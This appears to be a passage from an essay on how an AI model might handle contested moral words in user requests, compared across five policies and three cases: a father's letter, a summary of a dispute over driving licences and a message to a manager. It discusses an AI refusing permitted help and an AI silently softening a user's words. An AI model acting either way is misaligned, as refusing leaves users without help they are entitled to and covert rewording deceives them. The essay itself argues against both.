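Strict rules about words can also have unwanted effects. Askell and colleagues expect that training a model on even a narrow rule may change its behaviour much more broadly. A model that must always recommend professional help, even when this isn't in the person's interest, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person. A ban on "unchaste" might teach a model to avoid religious morality in general, or to treat religious users as people it has to manage. A developer would need to test for these effects as well as count how often the word appeared.

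### Five policies

An assistant that encounters a contested moral word could follow one of five policies. The table gives an example of what each might produce. In case C, a woman asks for a message that will stop her manager's "flirting" without making work unpleasant.

| Policy | Case A: the letter | Case B: the summary | Case C: the message to the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the user's word | "You have been unchaste." | "Illegal aliens" for one user, "undocumented immigrants" for the other | "Please stop flirting with me." |
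| Mark the word | "You have been what our community calls unchaste." | "People whom some call illegal aliens" | "Please stop what I have been calling flirting." |
| Replace the word silently | "You have behaved inappropriately." | "People without legal permission to live in the country" | "Please stop harassing me." |
| Suggest an alternative once, with a reason | The father's word, and a note to him offering another | The user's term, and a note offering a plainer one | Her word, and a note that the remarks may count as harassment |
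| Insist or refuse | No letter containing "unchaste" | No summary containing the user's term | No message that calls the remarks flirting |

### The father's letter

If the assistant adopts "unchaste", the father gets the letter he asked for and his daughter learns which standard he is judging her by. The letter may hurt her badly, but he chose the word and will sign the letter, so she will reasonably take the judgement as his.

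The assistant could make things worse by adding to what the father said. The models that revised students' essays added many adjectives and more negative language, so a father who used one harsh word might get back a page about shame and disappointment. If an assistant adopts his word, it should use it no more often or harshly than he did.

Marking the word works poorly in a text that somebody else will sign. Writing "what our community calls unchaste" turns the father's judgement into a report of other people's, and his daughter might wonder whether he agrees with them. Some fathers would welcome the ambiguity, but they should choose it themselves. Marking would be more natural if he had asked the assistant what the word means, because the assistant would then be giving its own explanation.

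Silently replacing the word might spare the daughter some pain, but it misleads both her and her father. If he doesn't notice the change, she will answer a milder letter than he meant to send, and they may discover the misunderstanding only when they meet. Askell and colleagues consider it a warning sign of manipulation if Claude expects a person to be upset on learning how it was influencing them. The father would surely be upset to learn that an assistant had secretly softened his letter.

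If the assistant made a suggestion, it would handle the letter much as it would handle the angry email under OpenAI's new rules. It could write the draft he asked for, add that his daughter may read "unchaste" as a verdict on her whole character, and offer "I think it is wrong for you to live together before you marry" as an alternative, leaving the choice to him. The reason it gives should help him with the letter. A paragraph on what is wrong with the concept of chastity would be a lecture he hadn't asked for, although the assistant could explain the criticisms if he asked.

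Refusing would do little to protect the daughter, because her father can write the word himself. It would also deny families who share his religion the help that the assistant gives other people in expressing their moral convictions. But the assistant should refuse if something in his message suggests danger, such as a draft letter that reminds his daughter what happens to unchaste women in their family. Similarly, Askell and colleagues would have Claude explain how to whittle a knife, but not to someone who wants the knife in order to kill his sister.

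Suppose 1,000 fathers ask an assistant for help with a letter that uses the word "unchaste." In this invented example, 600 chose the word carefully, 380 used it out of habit and would prefer something gentler if they thought about it, and 20 intend it as a threat but give no sign of this. If the assistant adopts the word, 380 fathers send a letter they would have wanted to change. If it refuses, the 20 can still write the word without an assistant, and the other 980 lose its help.

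A suggestion helps the 380 and takes the 600 a few seconds to read. Biased writing suggestions have changed people's opinions even after a warning, so some of the 600 may accept the gentler sentence just because it was suggested. If 60 of them do, they will have sent something weaker than they meant, while 380 fathers will have sent something they prefer. That is still a good result overall. But if only 30 fathers, instead of 380, had used the word out of habit, the suggestion would have misrepresented more people than it helped. A developer would have to find out which situation it is in, perhaps by asking users a week later whether the letter said what they wanted to say.

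### The summary of the licence dispute

In case B, the assistant is describing the dispute in its own words, so it can't defend a loaded term as the user's statement. Adopting each user's term will probably please both of them. But each asked for a summary to understand the dispute, and each gets one that makes one side's description look like the ordinary one. The people who need the licences also have an interest in how others describe them, and they take no part in either conversation.

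Replacing the term is much easier to defend here than in case A, because neither user asked for particular wording. OpenAI's 2025 rule against subjective terms and Anthropic's preference for neutral ones both support using a plain phrase. For most of the summary, the assistant could also explain which documents an applicant would have to show under the proposal instead of using a general label, because that would tell the user more than any of the labels.

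The plain phrase still isn't perfectly neutral. A supporter of the licences might object that it defines people by what they lack, and an opponent might object that it makes an offence sound like missing paperwork. It could also be inaccurate about someone whose application to stay is still undecided. The assistant can reduce these problems by telling the user, in half a sentence, that it replaced the contested word and why it chose this phrase.

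Marking is useful here because the choice of words is part of the dispute. A summary could report that opponents of the licences tend to write "illegal aliens" and supporters "undocumented immigrants", but it would have to mark both terms. An assistant that put quotation marks around one and used the other as ordinary English would be taking a side, and a test that swapped the terms would reveal it.

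An assistant that is already choosing the words of a summary has less reason to add a note suggesting an alternative term. Someone who asked about driving licences may take the note as criticism of how she talks and learn nothing more about licences. Betty, who stopped saying "illegal immigrant" in front of James without changing her mind, might react to the note in much the same way.

The question of whether to insist arises only if the user asks for a term. Suppose she replies that she needs "illegal alien" because she is preparing a speech for a politician who uses it. She has explicitly asked for one side's wording, which OpenAI's rules allow. If the assistant refuses her but would write "undocumented immigrant" for a speech on the other side, it is not treating the two users evenly.

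These policies would also have different effects on a whole population. Suppose half of users write one term and half write the other. The table compares three policies by the effective number of terms people would see, which is higher when wording is more varied.

| Policy in case B | Effective number of terms overall | Effective number inside each camp |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt each user's term | 2 | 1 |
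| Give everyone the same plain phrase | 1 | 1 |
| Report both terms equally, saying who uses them | 2 | 2 |

Adopting each user's term keeps both terms in use, but each camp sees only its own. The plain phrase gives everyone common ground, but one company would then be supplying a whole country's standard description of these people. Reporting both terms avoids these drawbacks but makes sentences longer and clumsier. An assistant could give both terms once at the start of a summary and use the plain phrase after that.

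### The manager's remarks

In case C, adopting the woman's word could leave her worse off than she realises. "Please stop flirting with me" is polite and might work. But "flirting" can sound light-hearted or mutual, and the manager might later point to the message as evidence that she saw it that way too. She may also not know that the remarks could break her employer's rules. Askell and colleagues want Claude to volunteer information if it reasonably concludes that the user would want it. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding was a form of lying. An assistant that recognised possible harassment and wrote the message without mentioning it would meet neither standard.

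Marking is the least helpful policy for her. The phrase "what I have been calling flirting" would puzzle the manager. If the assistant used the phrase "what you call flirting" when writing to her, she might think it doubted her account or blamed her for tolerating the remarks, when it meant that they might be more serious than she thought.

Whether silent replacement does harm depends on the new word. "Please stop harassing me" would accuse a man who has power over her job of harassment, which she has not decided to do. "Please stop commenting on my looks" avoids that accusation and is more precise than her own word, so it is probably the best sentence for the message. She can see the change when she reads the draft and would probably be satisfied with it, but she still wouldn't learn that she could make a complaint.

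The assistant could give her that draft with a short note that the remarks may count as sexual harassment under her employer's policy or local law, since she has already told him to stop. It could add that she might want to keep a record of them whether or not she complains. The assistant should write "may" because it has heard only her side and doesn't know her employer's rules. If she replies that she knows this and just wants the message, it should drop the subject.

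An assistant that insisted on the word "harassment" would deny the user help when she asked for it. She might send a worse message, or none. It would also make her accept a concept as a condition of getting help, which is a poor way to help someone whose manager already ignores what she wants.

Among 1,000 women who send this request, some will have considered the term "harassment" and rejected it, while others will never have thought of it. A note gives the first group one more sentence to read and could make a large difference to the second, so treating everyone alike is less worrying than in case A. But if the assistant mentioned harassment whenever somebody described an unwelcome compliment, users might begin to apply the concept to trivial incidents, and personnel departments might take it less seriously. The note is appropriate here because the manager has continued after the user asked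 him to stop.

### Where a single policy fails

Adopting the user's word is tolerable in the father's letter, but it gives the two readers in case B slanted summaries and may leave the woman in case C unaware of her options. Silently replacing it with plain language is reasonable in the summary but deceptive in the letter. A developer that wanted one rule would probably choose the suggestion, which suits both the father and the woman but is awkward in the summary and not enough when a letter contains a threat.

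Much of the difference depends on who is making the statement. The father will sign his letter, so he has a strong claim to decide what it says, whereas the assistant is responsible for its own description of a dispute. It also matters whether an alternative word would give the user new information. "Harassment" could lead the woman to rules and procedures she might not know about. "Inappropriate" gives the father no new information, and he already knows that other people view chastity differently.

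Suggesting an alternative "once" is also harder than it sounds, because if "once" meant once per conversation, a father who writes to his daughter every week would see the suggestion 52 times a year. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations could avoid this, and OpenAI's latest rules include guidance on using memories to understand what people want. But a father who kept "unchaste" in an angry letter in March may feel differently in June, when he writes to congratulate his daughter on a new job. The assistant could remember that he had declined the suggestion and raise it again only if the circumstances had clearly changed.

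Someone also has to decide which words deserve a note. Suppose the daughter asks the same assistant to help her reply to her father's letter, and she wants to call him "toxic" and "controlling". These words also condemn his whole character, and the assistant knows no more about him than it did about her. If it offered him a gentler way to describe her conduct, it should offer her a gentler way to describe his. A developer could send its model thousands of such pairs and count how often the model kept, changed or commented on each side's words. If the model questioned "unchaste" far more often than "toxic", the developer would have to explain why the father's moral vocabulary needed more scrutiny than the daughter's.
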